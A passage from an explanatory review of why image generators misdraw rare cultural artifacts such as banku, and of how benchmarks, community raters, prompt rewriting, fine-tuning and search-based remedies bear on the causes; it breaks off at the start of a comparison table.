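The experimenters could know the shares exactly by adding pictures of invented objects with invented names, as Gu and colleagues did with invented biographies in web text. The objects should range from very common to very rare and come in enough versions that a model cannot succeed by copying one picture. Only some should resemble ordinary things. The test should also include real dishes and costumes, and people who know them should judge the results.

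The most telling graph would show how well one model draws each concept, with a separate curve for each of the three corpora. If the concepts are data-limited, the curves should coincide when the horizontal axis shows the number of different pictures of each concept. If they are capacity-limited, the curves should coincide when the axis shows each concept's share of the corpus, and larger models' curves should start to rise at rarer concepts. The Telugu results suggest that the curves would not coincide perfectly on either axis, and that models trained on small corpora would come closer to the data-limited pattern.

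Saving the models at several points during training would guard against two mistakes. Models that have not yet repeated any pictures should score the same whichever corpus they use, so a gap at that stage, like the one on Dollar Street, would reveal a fault in the experiment. Scores still rising at the end would mean the models needed more training, which is easily mistaken for a lack of capacity. A second set of runs that showed the rare pictures more often, without adding new ones, would separately measure the effect of their share of the training data.

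Cost is no longer a good reason not to run this experiment. *Boogu-Image-0.1* puts the theoretical cost of training its base model at about $400,000. Nine runs at that price would cost $3.6 million, and the smaller models in the grid would cost much less than the largest.

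## Ratings of cultural accuracy by people who know the culture

A program can judge a picture of banku only if it has learned what banku looks like. Most automatic scores come from networks such as CLIP, which learned from the same kind of web pictures as the generators and may have missed the same dishes. If a generator draws a generic dumpling when asked for banku, such a network can still give the picture a high score.

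In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, researchers had the language model GPT-4o list what a picture of a mridangam, a South Indian drum, must show. The list omitted the black circular membrane on the drumheads, which gives the drum its tone. Every picture of the drum from DALL·E 3, FLUX.1 dev and two versions of Stable Diffusion lacked the membrane too. Even with criteria from people who know the objects, GPT-4o judged the pictures too leniently for five of the six objects. It accepted 17% of the pictures of a chundan vallam, a racing boat from Kerala, while the human annotator accepted none.

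Overlap between the training data of the generator and the scoring model can also inflate a score, a problem Rege and colleagues call generative entanglement. When they scored six generators with a CLIP model trained on LAION pictures, the three versions of Stable Diffusion scored highest. They suspect this is because Stable Diffusion was also trained on LAION. But that can't be the whole reason, because the same three also scored highest with SigLIP 2, which was trained on different data.

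### How CuRe scores a picture

CuRe contains 300 artifacts from 64 countries, with 50 each from food, art, fashion, architecture, celebrations and people. Each has a name, a category and a region, such as "banku", "dumpling" and "Ghana". The six generators are Stable Diffusion 1.5, XL and 3.5 Large, FLUX.1 dev, Ideogram 2.0 and DALL·E 3.

Rege and colleagues assume that a generator that has learned what something is should need only its name to draw it. They compare pictures generated from the name alone with pictures from prompts that add the category, the region or both. If the extra words change the picture a lot, the generator had probably not linked them to the name.

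One of their scores measures how closely a picture $I(a)$ from prompt $a$ resembles pictures from the category alone:

$$\phi(a) = \text{sim}\big(I(a),\, I(\text{category})\big)$$

Here sim is the cosine similarity between the features that a vision network finds in the pictures. With only the name in the prompt, pierogi scored 0.83 and banku 0.49. In other words, the generator drew pierogi much as it drew "a dumpling", but drew something quite different for banku. Another score measures the effect of adding the category:

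$$\Delta = 0.5 + \phi(\text{name, category}) - \phi(\text{name})$$

If the word "dumpling" makes no difference, $\Delta$ is 0.5. Suppose adding it brought both dishes to 0.85. Then $\Delta$ would be 0.52 for pierogi and 0.86 for banku.

These scores are easy to compute because they need no real photographs. But they only measure whether the generator has learned what kind of thing the name refers to, not whether the details are right. The generic dumpling that Ghanaians rejected would have scored well, while an accurate picture of a dumpling that looks unlike most others would have a low $\phi$.

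Other benchmarks cover fewer countries in more depth. CUBE, which Kannen and colleagues published in 2024, has 1,000 artifacts from eight countries, drawn from cuisine, landmarks and art. Kannen and colleagues also proposed a score for the diversity of a generator's pictures, adjusted for quality. Rege and colleagues found almost no correlation between that score and human ratings of accuracy. This is not much of a criticism of the score, since a generator's pictures can be varied and still inaccurate.

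### What CuRe's raters found

People rated three of the six generators: Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and FLUX.1 dev. For each artifact and generator, Rege and colleagues hired three people whose nationality matched the artifact's country, for a total of 2,700 surveys. The researchers also asked each person whether they identified with the country's culture, because earlier studies had mostly assumed that participants did.

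The raters scored pictures from 1 to 5 for similarity to four real photographs. The table shows how well several automatic scores agreed with these ratings, using Spearman rank correlation, where 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order. For the change score, a correlation closer to −1 is better.

| Automatic score | FLUX.1 dev | SD 3.5 Large | SD 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
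| Similarity to real photographs | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Similarity to the category ($\phi$) | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| Change on adding the category ($\Delta$) | −0.31 | −0.37 | 0.04 |
| Match with text giving name, category and region | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| Match with "culturally relevant to" the country | 0.11 | 0.00 | −0.04 |
| HPS v2, trained on popular preferences | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, given the photographs | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.40 |

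A correlation of 0.45 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the ranks. CuRe's scores come fairly close to scores that need photographs, but the change score fails on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the weakest generator.

Some of the disagreement comes from the raters. They also rated how likely they were to find the item in their country, and no automatic score had a correlation above 0.28 with their answers. For the Hardangerbunad, a Norwegian costume, one generator produced a picture of mountains and fjords. Rege and colleagues quote two raters who both noticed that the costume was missing, but one gave the picture a 1 and the other gave it a 5. A 5 is reasonable as a rating of how likely they were to find the scene in Norway, which has many fjords. The better measure of accuracy is a third question, about how likely the picture was to show the named artifact.

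On that question, FLUX.1 dev averaged 2.97 for artifacts from North America, 2.44 for Oceania, 2.27 for Africa, 2.26 for Europe, 2.25 for Asia and 2.11 for South America. Artifacts from richer countries averaged slightly higher than those from developing ones (2.38 versus 2.16). But European artifacts scored no better than African ones, perhaps because a Slovenian monument can be as obscure on the web as a Ghanaian dish.

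How often an artifact's name appears in captions predicted the ratings better, at least for some kinds of artifact. Rege and colleagues counted the names in the training data of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and compared the counts with the answers to the third question. The correlation was 0.59 for food, 0.40 for celebrations and 0.34 for fashion, but only 0.10 for architecture and 0.04 for art. Many of the buildings and artworks hardly appear in the captions, so their counts may not differ enough to predict anything. The result for food supports the earlier findings on frequency, this time using ratings from people who know the dishes. Like those findings, it cannot separate the effect of a name's count from that of its share of the captions, because the two are proportional within one corpus.

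### Evaluations led by communities

People may not know an artifact even if it comes from their own country. *Back to the Communities* (Kiden, Peter and colleagues, 2025) used Google's Gemini to generate 312 pictures of eight countries: Ireland, Kazakhstan, Mexico, Nigeria, Pakistan, South Korea, Switzerland and Uganda. A research team member from each country rated the pictures, along with two or three others from the same culture. When Gemini put Bavarian lederhosen on a Swiss person, the only German-speaking Swiss rater objected, and the French-speaking raters did not notice the mistake.

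The raters found most pictures only partly right. They judged nearly 75% stereotypical, and about half of those also demeaning. Gemini showed Uganda as rural and poor even when the prompt named Kampala, the capital. In five of the eight groups, raters complained that the clothes were too patterned or theatrical for everyday wear. Kazakh raters saw Uzbek and Russian elements in pictures of their national dress, and South Korean raters saw Chinese and Japanese elements in pictures of their country.

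These percentages are rough because each country had only three or four raters. Kiden and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. The average across all questions ranged from 0.53 in the Pakistani group to −0.06 in the Nigerian group. Groups whose members were similar in age and sex tended to agree more, so high agreement may partly reflect too little variety among the raters.

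In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), one person rated images on behalf of each community. The raters were the leads of three disability organisations, two in Kenya for people with vision impairments and people of short stature respectively, and one in the United States for little people. Each community first assembled 400 photographs that show how it wants to be portrayed. The leads then rated pictures from Imagen 4 Ultra, GPT-Image-1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo.

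Common automatic scores agreed poorly with the leads' ratings. On Kendall's tau, a measure of rank agreement, a CLIP-based score reached between 0.02 and 0.13, and HPS v2 between 0.02 and 0.17. A model the researchers trained on each lead's own ratings reached 0.22, 0.35 and 0.50. The maximum achievable agreement may not be very high, since one lead who rated some pictures again six months later agreed only moderately with their earlier ratings.

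These ratings cover more than accuracy. One Kenyan lead would give a high rating to a respectful picture of a blind pupil working in an inclusive classroom, even if the braille device was slightly wrong. The researchers also screened out and replaced offensive pictures, such as a blind person wearing a blindfold, so the ratings can't show how often the generators fail.

### How much has changed since 2024

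Between 2022 and 2024, generated pictures improved much faster in appeal than in cultural accuracy. Rege and colleagues compare their ratings with Image Arena, a website where people choose the better of two pictures made from the same prompt. Image Arena's results imply that Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large would beat Stable Diffusion 1.5, which came out two years earlier, about 93% of the time. But when raters scored whether the picture showed the named artifact, the newer generator averaged 2.53 out of 5 and the older one 2.18. FLUX.1 dev averaged 2.25, which is within the noise of Stable Diffusion 1.5's average.

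The best evidence since then comes from *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*. Its criteria came from workshops with ten blind or low-vision people in the UK, nine people from Tamil Nadu and eight from Kerala. A researcher who had run the workshops then applied the criteria to ten pictures of each object from each generator. A picture had to meet every criterion to pass.

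| Object | Accepted, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Guide cane | 20 |
| Pallanguzhi (board game) | 9 |
| Kasavu sari | 6 |
| Mridangam (drum) | 5 |
| Braille notetaker | 4 |
| Chundan vallam (racing boat) | 0 |

All five accepted drums must have come from GPT-Image-1, released in 2025, because every drum from the other four generators, released in 2023 or 2024, lacked the membrane. GPT-Image-1 was clearly better at drums, but half of its ten still failed, and it never drew an acceptable racing boat. Its rejected drums failed mainly because they had decorative patterns that a mridangam should not have, while the other generators' drums broke a much wider range of criteria.

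Human ratings of generators newer than GPT-Image-1 are scarce. *Jury Duty* (2026) used Gemini 3 Pro Image to study how AI judges handle culturally ambiguous pictures, rather than to rate the generator. Its ten human raters had to identify with the culture, speak the language and spend at least ten hours a week on the country's social media. Automatic scores suggest that current commercial generators are well ahead of small open ones. On a benchmark covering 244 countries and regions, *ToolArtist* (2026) reports 28.62 for Google's Nano Banana Pro and 7.41 for Janus-Pro-7B. The earlier Nano Banana scored 29.67, so Google's newer model was no better on this test.

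Cultural accuracy has therefore improved since 2024 for at least one object, the mridangam, but GPT-Image-1 still failed every time on the racing boat. Nobody seems to have asked people to rate images of the same named artifacts from a 2024 generator and a late 2026 one, so we don't know how large any wider improvement is.

### Wrong pictures and Western defaults

A generator that draws a bank when the prompt says "banku" has failed to draw what the user named. In workshops that Kiden and colleagues ran, the prompt "standard breakfast" failed in a different way. Bacon and eggs is a breakfast, but the generator almost always drew it even though the prompt didn't specify which breakfast to draw.

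A model can have a default of this kind even when it has enough capacity and examples. Suppose that 80% of the breakfasts in a corpus are bacon and eggs. A generator that has learned the corpus perfectly will draw bacon and eggs 80% of the time, and adding more data in the same proportions won't change that. If it draws them 99% of the time, training or later processing has exaggerated the imbalance. Comparing the share in the output with the share in the corpus would distinguish the two cases.

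Other prompts name a country but no artifact. For "a birthday party in Ireland", for example, Gemini drew leprechaun hats and shamrocks. Many of the pictures in that study came from prompts like this. They show what a generator associates with a country, but are weak evidence of whether it can draw a particular rare dish.

Some of these associations enter before image generation begins. In *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026) studied DALL·E 3, Imagen 4 and GPT-Image-1.5, in which a language model first rewrites the user's prompt, usually without the user seeing it. They submitted 280 everyday prompts, such as "a living room", first without a country and then for 31 combinations of country or region and language. They measured how much naming the place changed the rewritten prompt, calculated as one minus a cosine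 similarity.

The United States had the lowest figures in all three systems, from 0.21 to 0.31, so the rewriters' unstated default is closest to an American scene. Finland had the highest, at up to 0.47. Some of the difference may come from translation, because the Finnish prompts were in Finnish or Swedish. The words the rewriters added are stronger evidence. They included snow and pine trees in prompts about Finnish advertising and politics, and pyramids in scenes of modern Egypt.

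Urman and colleagues tested whether the rewriting changes the pictures by giving the original and rewritten prompts to two image models that have no rewriting step. Kangaroos and the outback became distinctive of the Australian pictures only with the rewritten prompts. Some Indian markers, such as bindis and dhotis, also appeared with the original prompts, so the image models had learned those associations themselves. The main test covered only the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and India, although a smaller test for Switzerland gave a similar result.

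### Telling the causes apart

A rating shows that a generator got a named artifact wrong, but not why. There are at least six possible causes, and each would have an effect that the others would not.

| Possible cause | Observation that would point to it |
|---|---|
| Lost capacity | A larger network trained on the same data succeeds, while new pictures at the same share do not help the smaller one |
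| Absent data | The corpus contains few pictures of the artifact, and new ones help at the same share and model size |
| English-only captions | Pictures exist with captions in another language, and adding them with English captions helps more than adding them untranslated |
| Weak text encoder | The same image network, trained on the same pairs with a better encoder, succeeds |
| Tuning towards popular taste | The generator succeeds before the tuning and fails after it, from the same prompt and starting noise |
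| Hidden prompt rewriting | The image network succeeds with the user's own words and fails with the rewritten ones |

A single wrong picture can have several causes. An image generator may fail to link the name "banku" to a dumpling because its encoder is weak or because too few captions use the name. It may also miss the details that distinguish banku from other dumplings because it was trained on too few pictures of banku or has too little capacity.

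Describing the object can help test the encoder if the description is good. For the South Indian objects, the rubric researchers gave Stable Diffusion and FLUX.1 dev longer prompts written by DALL·E 3's rewriter. Both still mostly failed, so recognising the name was not their only difficulty. But if the rewriter lacked information about the black membrane, that detail would have been missing from the prompt.

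English-only captions are the least studied of the six. Typing the prompt in the local language can test their effect only on some systems. In the study by Urman and colleagues, DALL·E 3 and Imagen 4 turned every prompt into English first, so the image network never received the Finnish or Arabic words.

Some evidence suggests that tuning generators to popular taste contributes to these errors. Appeal rose much faster than accuracy between the generators in CuRe, and the unwanted patterns on GPT-Image-1's drums look purely decorative. The theatrical clothes in Gemini's pictures could have the same origin, but they could also come from the training data, because tourists photograph festivals more than ordinary clothes. Rege and colleagues cite an estimate that tourists took about 47% of the pictures from under-represented countries in one large Flickr collection. Popular taste also doesn't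 always conflict with accuracy. HPS v2's scores hardly tracked the ratings of the disability organisations, but they matched those of CuRe's raters about as well as Gemini's did.

The ratings provide only weak evidence about how capacity and training data affect cultural accuracy. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and FLUX.1 dev are larger than Stable Diffusion 1.5 and were trained on far more images, yet raters found them only slightly more accurate, or no more accurate. This suggests that neither more capacity nor more data is enough by itself, though the captions, encoders and tuning also changed. The two sizes of Janus-Pro are a closer comparison. On the 244-region benchmark, the seven-billion-parameter version scored 7.41 and the one-billion-parameter version scored 3.41. This suggests that capacity helps, but a larger model may also follow prompts better in general.

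Prompt rewriting and taste tuning are the easiest causes to check, because a developer can switch off the rewriter or go back to an earlier version of the network without training anything. The developer can then search the corpus for the pictures and captions. Training a larger network to test whether capacity was the problem is worthwhile only if the corpus contains them and the encoder distinguishes the name from its neighbours.

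## What remedies reveal about the cause

A remedy that works is evidence of what was wrong, provided it changed only one thing. If a generator draws banku correctly after training on the same photographs more often, those photographs were good enough. If it succeeds from different starting noise, the network had already learned how to draw banku. Most remedies change two or three things at once, which makes their success harder to interpret. Reserving weights for rare classes and sampling rare languages more often, both covered earlier, helped without adding new examples.

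### Learning more from half the facts

Gu and colleagues improved a language model's recall by deleting training data, which should not help if the model lacked data. They trained a model with 410 million parameters on a mix of web text and 1.28 million invented biographies, and it recalled almost nothing from the biographies. When they randomly deleted half of the biographies before training, the model recalled 37.46% of the facts.

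| Part of the collection kept | Facts recalled | Recalled among the people kept |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 23.53% | 94% |
| 50% | 37.46% | 75% |
| 56.25% | 39.81% | 71% |
| 62.5% | near zero | near zero |
| 100% | near zero | near zero |

The middle column appears to give percentages of the whole collection, and the last column follows from that reading.

The threshold share explains this pattern. If biographies make up a fraction $r$ of the text and describe $S$ people equally often, each biography has a share of $r/S$. Deleting half the people without changing $r$ doubles the share of everyone who remains. The model learns a biography only if its share exceeds the threshold $f_{\text{thres}}$, so the largest collection it can learn has

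$$S_{\max} = \frac{r}{f_{\text{thres}}}$$

people. In a collection slightly larger than that, every biography falls below the threshold at once, which would explain the collapse between 56.25% and 62.5%.

The numbers are also consistent with the earlier experiments, assuming that biographies made up 20% of the text. Keeping half of the biographies gives each remaining one a share of one in 3.2 million, the same share at which the same model recalled about 80% of the full collection in a 40% mix. Keeping 62.5% gives each a share of one in four million, close to the one in 4.3 million at which the model had failed in a 30% mix.

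Extra repetition does not seem to explain the gain from deleting biographies, though the model does train on each remaining one more often. With half the collection, it trained on each biography at most about 150 times. In a longer run with the full collection, it trained on each one about 200 times and still recalled almost nothing.

The obvious alternative, raising $r$, did not teach the model the biographies even at a 30% mix. It also lowered the model's average accuracy on five general tests by 2.09%, which Gu and colleagues consider unacceptable.

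### Saying the same thing in fewer words

Adding short entries to the training text can also raise a fact's share, without deleting other facts. Gu and colleagues also further trained an existing model on text that was 10% real Wikipedia biographies, covering 275,000 people. Deleting half the biographies made the model learn four times as many facts. The researchers then kept all the people and added very short entries with only a name, a birth date and an occupation. Biographies still made up 10% of the text, but each fact appeared more often because the short entries took so few words.

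When the short entries were together 10% as long as the original collection, each fact came up about twice as often and the model learned four times as many facts. At 30%, facts came up about three times as often and the model learned 20 times as many. One would expect such disproportionate gains near a threshold, although the model started from a low base. The method also only helps with facts that fit the short form, so an entry with a birth date and an occupation doesn't help the model learn other facts about the person.

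Photographs are harder to condense than text. A developer could crop pictures of banku to remove the table and the other diners, or add small copies that take less computing power to process. It is not known whether either method would lift a rare dish above its threshold.

### Choosing which cultures to keep

Suppose a generator can learn a dish only if it appears in at least one in a million training pictures, and regional dishes make up 1% of those pictures. The generator can then learn 10,000 dishes with equal shares. With 20,000 dishes, each has a share of one in two million, and the generator learns none of them. Removing half the dishes would let it learn the other half, provided the remaining dishes still made up 1% of the pictures.

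Nobody minds if a researcher deletes an invented person, but every dish belongs to somebody's culture. Choosing dishes at random would favour no one, while keeping those with the most pictures or requests would favour the ones that are already best known.

If the threshold were sharp, deletion would not harm the cultures whose dishes were removed, because the generator would not have learned those dishes anyway. Real generators probably learn some rare dishes partially, so deletion could remove even the generic version. Deletion could also do lasting harm if the developer later used the same reduced corpus to train a larger model that could have learned all 20,000 dishes.

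A developer can avoid the choice by giving dishes 2% of the training pictures, though this makes the model somewhat worse at everything else. The earlier example with three concepts suggests that this loss can be small. Leaving the mix alone also favors some cultures, since the CLIP filters described earlier already discard some cultures' pictures more than others.

### Searching for better starting noise

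Some failures may have nothing to do with storage. Samuel and colleagues used Stable Diffusion to generate 100 pictures of each of ImageNet's 1,000 kinds of object, then used a separate network to identify the objects. For the quarter of objects that were rarest in the training captions, the network recognised about half of the pictures.

That average could mean that the generator draws each rare object correctly from half of all starting noise, or that it always succeeds with half of the objects and never with the rest. Only in the first case would a user gain much by trying again. If a fraction $s$ of starting noise works, the chance of at least one success in $n$ tries is

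$$1-(1-s)^n$$

If each try succeeds with probability $s$, at least one of five independent tries succeeds 97% of the time when $s$ is one half, but only 5% of the time when $s$ is one in a hundred.

Samuel and colleagues' method, SeedSelect, searches for good noise instead of waiting for luck. It usually needs three to five photographs of the object. The program draws a picture, measures how much it differs from the photographs, and adjusts the starting noise to reduce the difference. It then draws again, and repeats this until the difference stops shrinking. The network's parameters never change. The difference is a weighted sum of two parts:

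$$L = \lambda L_{\text{semantic}} + (1-\lambda)L_{\text{appearance}}$$

The semantic part compares CLIP's features for the picture with the average features of the photographs. The appearance part compares compressed versions of the images point by point. A search takes one to four minutes.

People compared SeedSelect's pictures with those of a version of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on real photographs. For ImageNet objects with fewer than 10,000 training examples, they preferred SeedSelect's picture 69% of the time and the fine-tuned model's 16% of the time, and rejected both in the other 15%. For objects with over a million examples, the two methods were almost tied.

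This suggests that the original network had stored a lot about those rare objects. But the search also brings in information from the photographs. Starting noise consists of thousands of numbers, so the search could encode an object's rough shape and colours in it. Running SeedSelect on an invented object that appears in no training picture would show how much it can do without stored knowledge. The closest existing evidence to such a test is that SeedSelect drew poor pictures of concepts with only a few examples in the corpus. Its success is therefore good evidence that Stable Diffusion had stored knowledge of pay phones, which it often drew badly, but weaker evidence that it had stored knowledge of something as rare as banku.

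### Fine-tuning on a few pictures

Fine-tuning means training a finished network further on a small, chosen set of pictures. If all of them show banku, its share of the training pictures rises from perhaps one in ten million to 100%, and no updates from other concepts interfere.

Full fine-tuning adjusts every parameter. A low-rank adapter leaves each original matrix $W$ alone and learns a small correction:

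$$W' = W + BA$$

The product $BA$ has the same form as the reserved weights of Hong and colleagues, but the developer adds it after the main training. A rank-8 adapter for a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix has 16,384 adjustable numbers, 1.6% as many as the matrix itself. Textual Inversion changes even less, because it freezes the whole network and learns only a new list of numbers to stand for the concept's name.

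Comparing these methods could help locate the problem. If a new list of numbers for the name is enough, the network could already draw banku and only lacked the link to the word. If that fails but an adapter works, the network probably lacked some of the visual features too.

An adapter adds parameters during fine-tuning, but the program can then add $BA$ to $W$ and get a network of the original size. If that network draws banku well, size alone did not prevent the original from doing so. This result would still fit the capacity account, in which a network has room for any one rare concept but uses it for others, and would also fit the data account if the fine-tuning pictures are new. Fine-tuning only on pictures already in the corpus would be a better test, because success would then show that their low share of the corpus was the problem.

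A single adapter provides little evidence about whether capacity is scarce. A better test would merge adapters for thousands of rare concepts into one network and check whether common concepts got worse as more adapters were added. Some of the damage might come from interference between adapters, so a network trained on all the concepts together would be a useful comparison.

Even small-scale fine-tuning has side effects. In Samuel and colleagues' tests, full fine-tuning on ImageNet photographs worsened Stable Diffusion's FID from 6.4 to 10.2 and lowered a diversity score from 0.37 to 0.20. The test pictures showed the same kinds of object as the training pictures, so the network's output became less varied even for the kinds of object it had been trained on.

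An adapter limits the damage, because switching it off restores the original network exactly. While it is on, it can still make images for unrelated prompts resemble its few training pictures. Those figures come from full fine-tuning and do not show how much forgetting an adapter causes.

Samuel and colleagues also point out that Textual Inversion and DreamBooth, another fine-tuning method, tend to learn one particular cat rather than a type of cat. For banku, they might produce the same plate from the same restaurant every time. Learning each concept takes 30 to 60 minutes on one A100 graphics processor, so 10,000 concepts would take 5,000 to 10,000 hours.

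### Larger generators

Wang, Feng and colleagues compared two sizes of one open generator, FLUX.2 Klein, in *Search Beyond What Can Be Taught* (July 2026). (This is not the Wang behind the corpus of 100 billion pairs.) They analysed 20,840 prompts from a commercial image service and built SearchGen-20K, a dataset of requests that depend on knowledge of the world, such as Bhutan's flag or a carved dragon from Oaxaca. An AI judge checks each picture against a list of details. The table shows each model's score out of 100 on 651 difficult prompts.

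| Measure | 4 billion parameters | 9 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Required details | 19.8 | 24.2 |
| Resemblance to reference pictures | 11.9 | 16.9 |
| Image quality | 37.2 | 36.8 |

The larger FLUX.2 model got more details right than the smaller one, but its pictures did not look better. This is what we would expect if a generator's size limits how much it can store. The two sizes of Janus-Pro in the previous section differed in the same direction. But we don't know whether the models in either comparison were trained on the same pictures for the same length of time, and both FLUX.2 models failed most of the checks.

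OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 scored 71.2 on required details. If every doubling in size raised the score as much as going from four to nine billion parameters did, an open model would need about 11 more doublings to match it. Two models are far too few for a forecast, but the size of the gap suggests that making models larger is an inefficient way to close it.

A mixture of experts is a way to add parameters that takes less computation. It contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to only a few of them. In the language models described earlier, even the idle parameters seemed to help recall obscure facts.

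A mixture of experts might also reduce interference if training on common pictures rarely changed the experts that handle rare ones. However, training usually pushes the router to spread inputs about evenly across the experts, so few would be left for rare concepts. The language results are only suggestive for image generators until a direct test compares a mixture of experts with an ordinary network that uses the same computing power and data.

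### Telling the generator what to draw

A user can also supply the missing knowledge in the prompt. *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* asked Stable Diffusion 3 for "a photo of a Chundan Vallam", which is a racing boat, and the model drew homes, people and food. The longer prompts from the previous section described a long, slender wooden boat with a rising bow, but they did not produce an acceptable one either.

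*Knowledge Visualization* (Zhao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) pairs each of its school science diagrams with a brief prompt that names the subject and a detailed one that describes what must appear. A generator that fails only with the brief prompt lacks knowledge of the subject, while one that also fails with the detailed prompt has trouble drawing what the prompt describes. The same design would suit dishes and costumes, as long as someone who knows them writes the descriptions.

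A photograph can give an image generator visual details that words leave out. In one common method, an image adapter converts the photograph into features that the network can use alongside the encoded prompt at each denoising step. *ImageRAG* (2025) automates the choice of photograph. A vision-language model compares the generator's first picture with the prompt, identifies what is missing, and retrieves pictures of it as references for another attempt. This improved pictures of rare concepts from three generators, without retraining any of them for retrieval.

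In *SAVIER*, Thai, Khong and Le (2026) tested descriptions and photographs on 50 Vietnamese concepts, including water puppets and a type of coffee filter. They listed the features a correct picture of each concept must show, and an AI model judged how many were present. The table gives the average percentage of features present, weighted by importance.

| Input | SDXL | FLUX.1 dev |
|---|---|---|
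| Original prompt | 52.9 | 44.8 |
| Expanded description | 55.6 | 59.1 |
| Expanded description and photographs | 72.3 | 65.3 |
| Description, photographs and automatic corrections | 69.6 | 67.3 |

The generators seem to have lacked different information. FLUX.1 dev gained 14 points when a description was added to the prompt, so it could draw many features once they were named. Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) gained little from the description but almost 17 points from photographs, perhaps because its text encoders extracted less information from the longer prompt.

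The automatic corrections made no clear difference to these scores, so most of the improvement came from the one or two photographs. With both photographs and corrections, scores still fell below those of the expanded description on eight of the 50 prompts for SDXL and ten for FLUX.1 dev. SDXL's red-brick Cham tower became recognisable, while FLUX.1 dev's became less recognisable. People have not yet rated these pictures.

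Both networks could draw features that they had failed to draw from the name, so they were not simply unable to depict them. But this does not explain why training had left the information out. A network could lack the details of a coffee filter because its training data included too few pictures of one or because it had used its capacity for other concepts, and a photograph would help in either case.

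### Searching the web before drawing

A search agent is a model that looks for information before the generator starts. The agent in *Gen-Searcher* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) can search for text and pictures and read web pages. It decides after each result whether to continue, then sends the generator a detailed prompt and a few reference pictures.

Feng and colleagues first trained this agent on examples of good searches, then rewarded it both for gathering the right information and for the quality of the final picture. They needed the first reward because an open generator such as Qwen-Image could produce a bad picture from correct information. On their test of 630 prompts, the agent raised the scores of Qwen-Image and Seedream 4.5 by about 16 points out of 100. It added only about three points for Google's Nano Banana Pro, which could already search for text. Nano Banana Pro had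 also drawn the pictures that served as correct answers, which may have raised its score even without the agent.

Commercial systems did much better than open ones in the SearchGen tests. Open generators did fairly well on 100 easier prompts but fell to between 22 and 28 points on prompts that require outside knowledge. Nano Banana Pro dropped only from 75.0 to 65.3, and GPT-Image-2 lost 0.1 points and scored 71.0. Wang and colleagues attribute the commercial systems' advantage to built-in search, but these systems may also be larger or have better training data. The researchers chose the easier prompts because generators already handled them well, so part of the open models' drop comes from that selection.

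Their tests with an added search agent give clearer evidence, because the generator stays the same. These are the scores for Qwen-Image.

| Type of prompt | No search | Search for everything | Selective search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs no outside knowledge | 67.4 | 59.5 | 75.0 |
| Needs reference pictures | 32.8 | 39.7 | 44.4 |
| Needs facts from text | 20.5 | 25.3 | 28.5 |

Searching for references on every prompt made Qwen-Image worse at prompts it could already handle. Some references replaced correct knowledge with something wrong, and the generator copied others too closely. Selective search avoided this, but it had an unfair advantage because the system drew each picture with and without search and kept the better one. The second attempt may explain much of the gain on prompts that needed no search. Even with that help, Qwen-Image scored far below GPT-Image-2 on the difficult prompts.

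These tests came before OpenAI's newest generator. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), people now make 4 billion pictures a week with its tools. If only one in a hundred needed a lookup, that would be 40 million lookups a week.

### When search finds the wrong picture

Search works only if the web contains a usable picture and the agent can recognise it. Li, Qin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agentic Image Generation in the Wild* with 500 prompts about things that first appeared in the news in July 2026, such as new sports kits and products. They kept only subjects for which at least half of the image search results showed something else.

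The best search system built on a frontier model found the right reference for 51.5% of the prompts. With built-in search, GPT-Image-2's pictures scored 26.4 out of 100, Nano Banana Pro's 26.1 and Nano Banana 2's 34.9. GPT-Image-2 scored much higher in the SearchGen tests, which suggests that lookup works better for subjects with a long record on the web, although the two benchmarks score pictures differently.

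Li and colleagues then trained a small agent to read about the subject first, compare candidate pictures with what it had read, and crop them to show only the subject. The agent found the right reference for 67.2% of prompts. Nano Banana Pro scored 58.9 with these references, more than twice its score with its own search. The generator did not change, and the subjects were probably too new to be in its training data, so neither its capacity nor that data explains the improvement.

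Searches for banku can fail in similar ways, even though the dish is not new. Results may include fufu and kenkey, two other Ghanaian dough dishes, and many photographs show banku beside soup and fish. A generator given one of these photographs may draw the wrong dough or copy the whole table. In the news test, cropping the reference image raised the score for drawing the right subject by 3.8 points with Nano Banana Pro and 6.3 with Qwen-Image-Edit.

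Some things have no good picture online. A search agent's results also reflect the web's biases, so if tourists took most of the available photographs of a costume, the agent will probably return the festival version.

### What a generator can learn from its searches

Wang and colleagues define a boundary between what a generator knows and what it has to look up. For each piece of knowledge $k$, they take the average gain in picture quality $Q$ from searching:

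$$g_k = \mathbb{E}\left[Q_{\text{with search}} - Q_{\text{without search}}\right]$$

The rule classifies knowledge as something the generator can hold internally if $g_k$ is below a small tolerance. This is reasonable for deciding when to search, but it is a poor measure of what the generator has stored, because $g_k$ is also small when a search returns the wrong dish or the generator can't use the photograph, even if the generator knows nothing about the dish.

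The next experiment tried to move the boundary by fine-tuning the generator. The generator drew several pictures from each searched prompt, a judge scored them, and training made the generator more likely to produce the best picture than the worst. With the same search agent, the four-billion-parameter FLUX.2 Klein improved from 26.4 to 29.2 on prompts that need outside knowledge. Its score on the easier prompts barely changed, from 54.6 to 54.0.

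The small model improved on difficult prompts without an obvious loss elsewhere, which suggests that it had unused capacity. The evidence is modest because the same kind of judge scored the pictures in training and testing. Part of the gain may also come from using references better, although the generator's scores without search improved too.

Fine-tuning can't cover everything people ask for. Of the 31,537 visual subjects that Wang and colleagues extracted from user requests, 93.1% appeared in only one prompt. Some are well known and would be in any large corpus, but a developer who added pictures only of subjects already requested would miss most of the subjects requested next.

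### The remedies compared

The gains below come from different tests, so they are not comparable. "Access" means how easily a generator can use what it has already stored.

| Remedy | What it changes | Measured gain | Cost | Account it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
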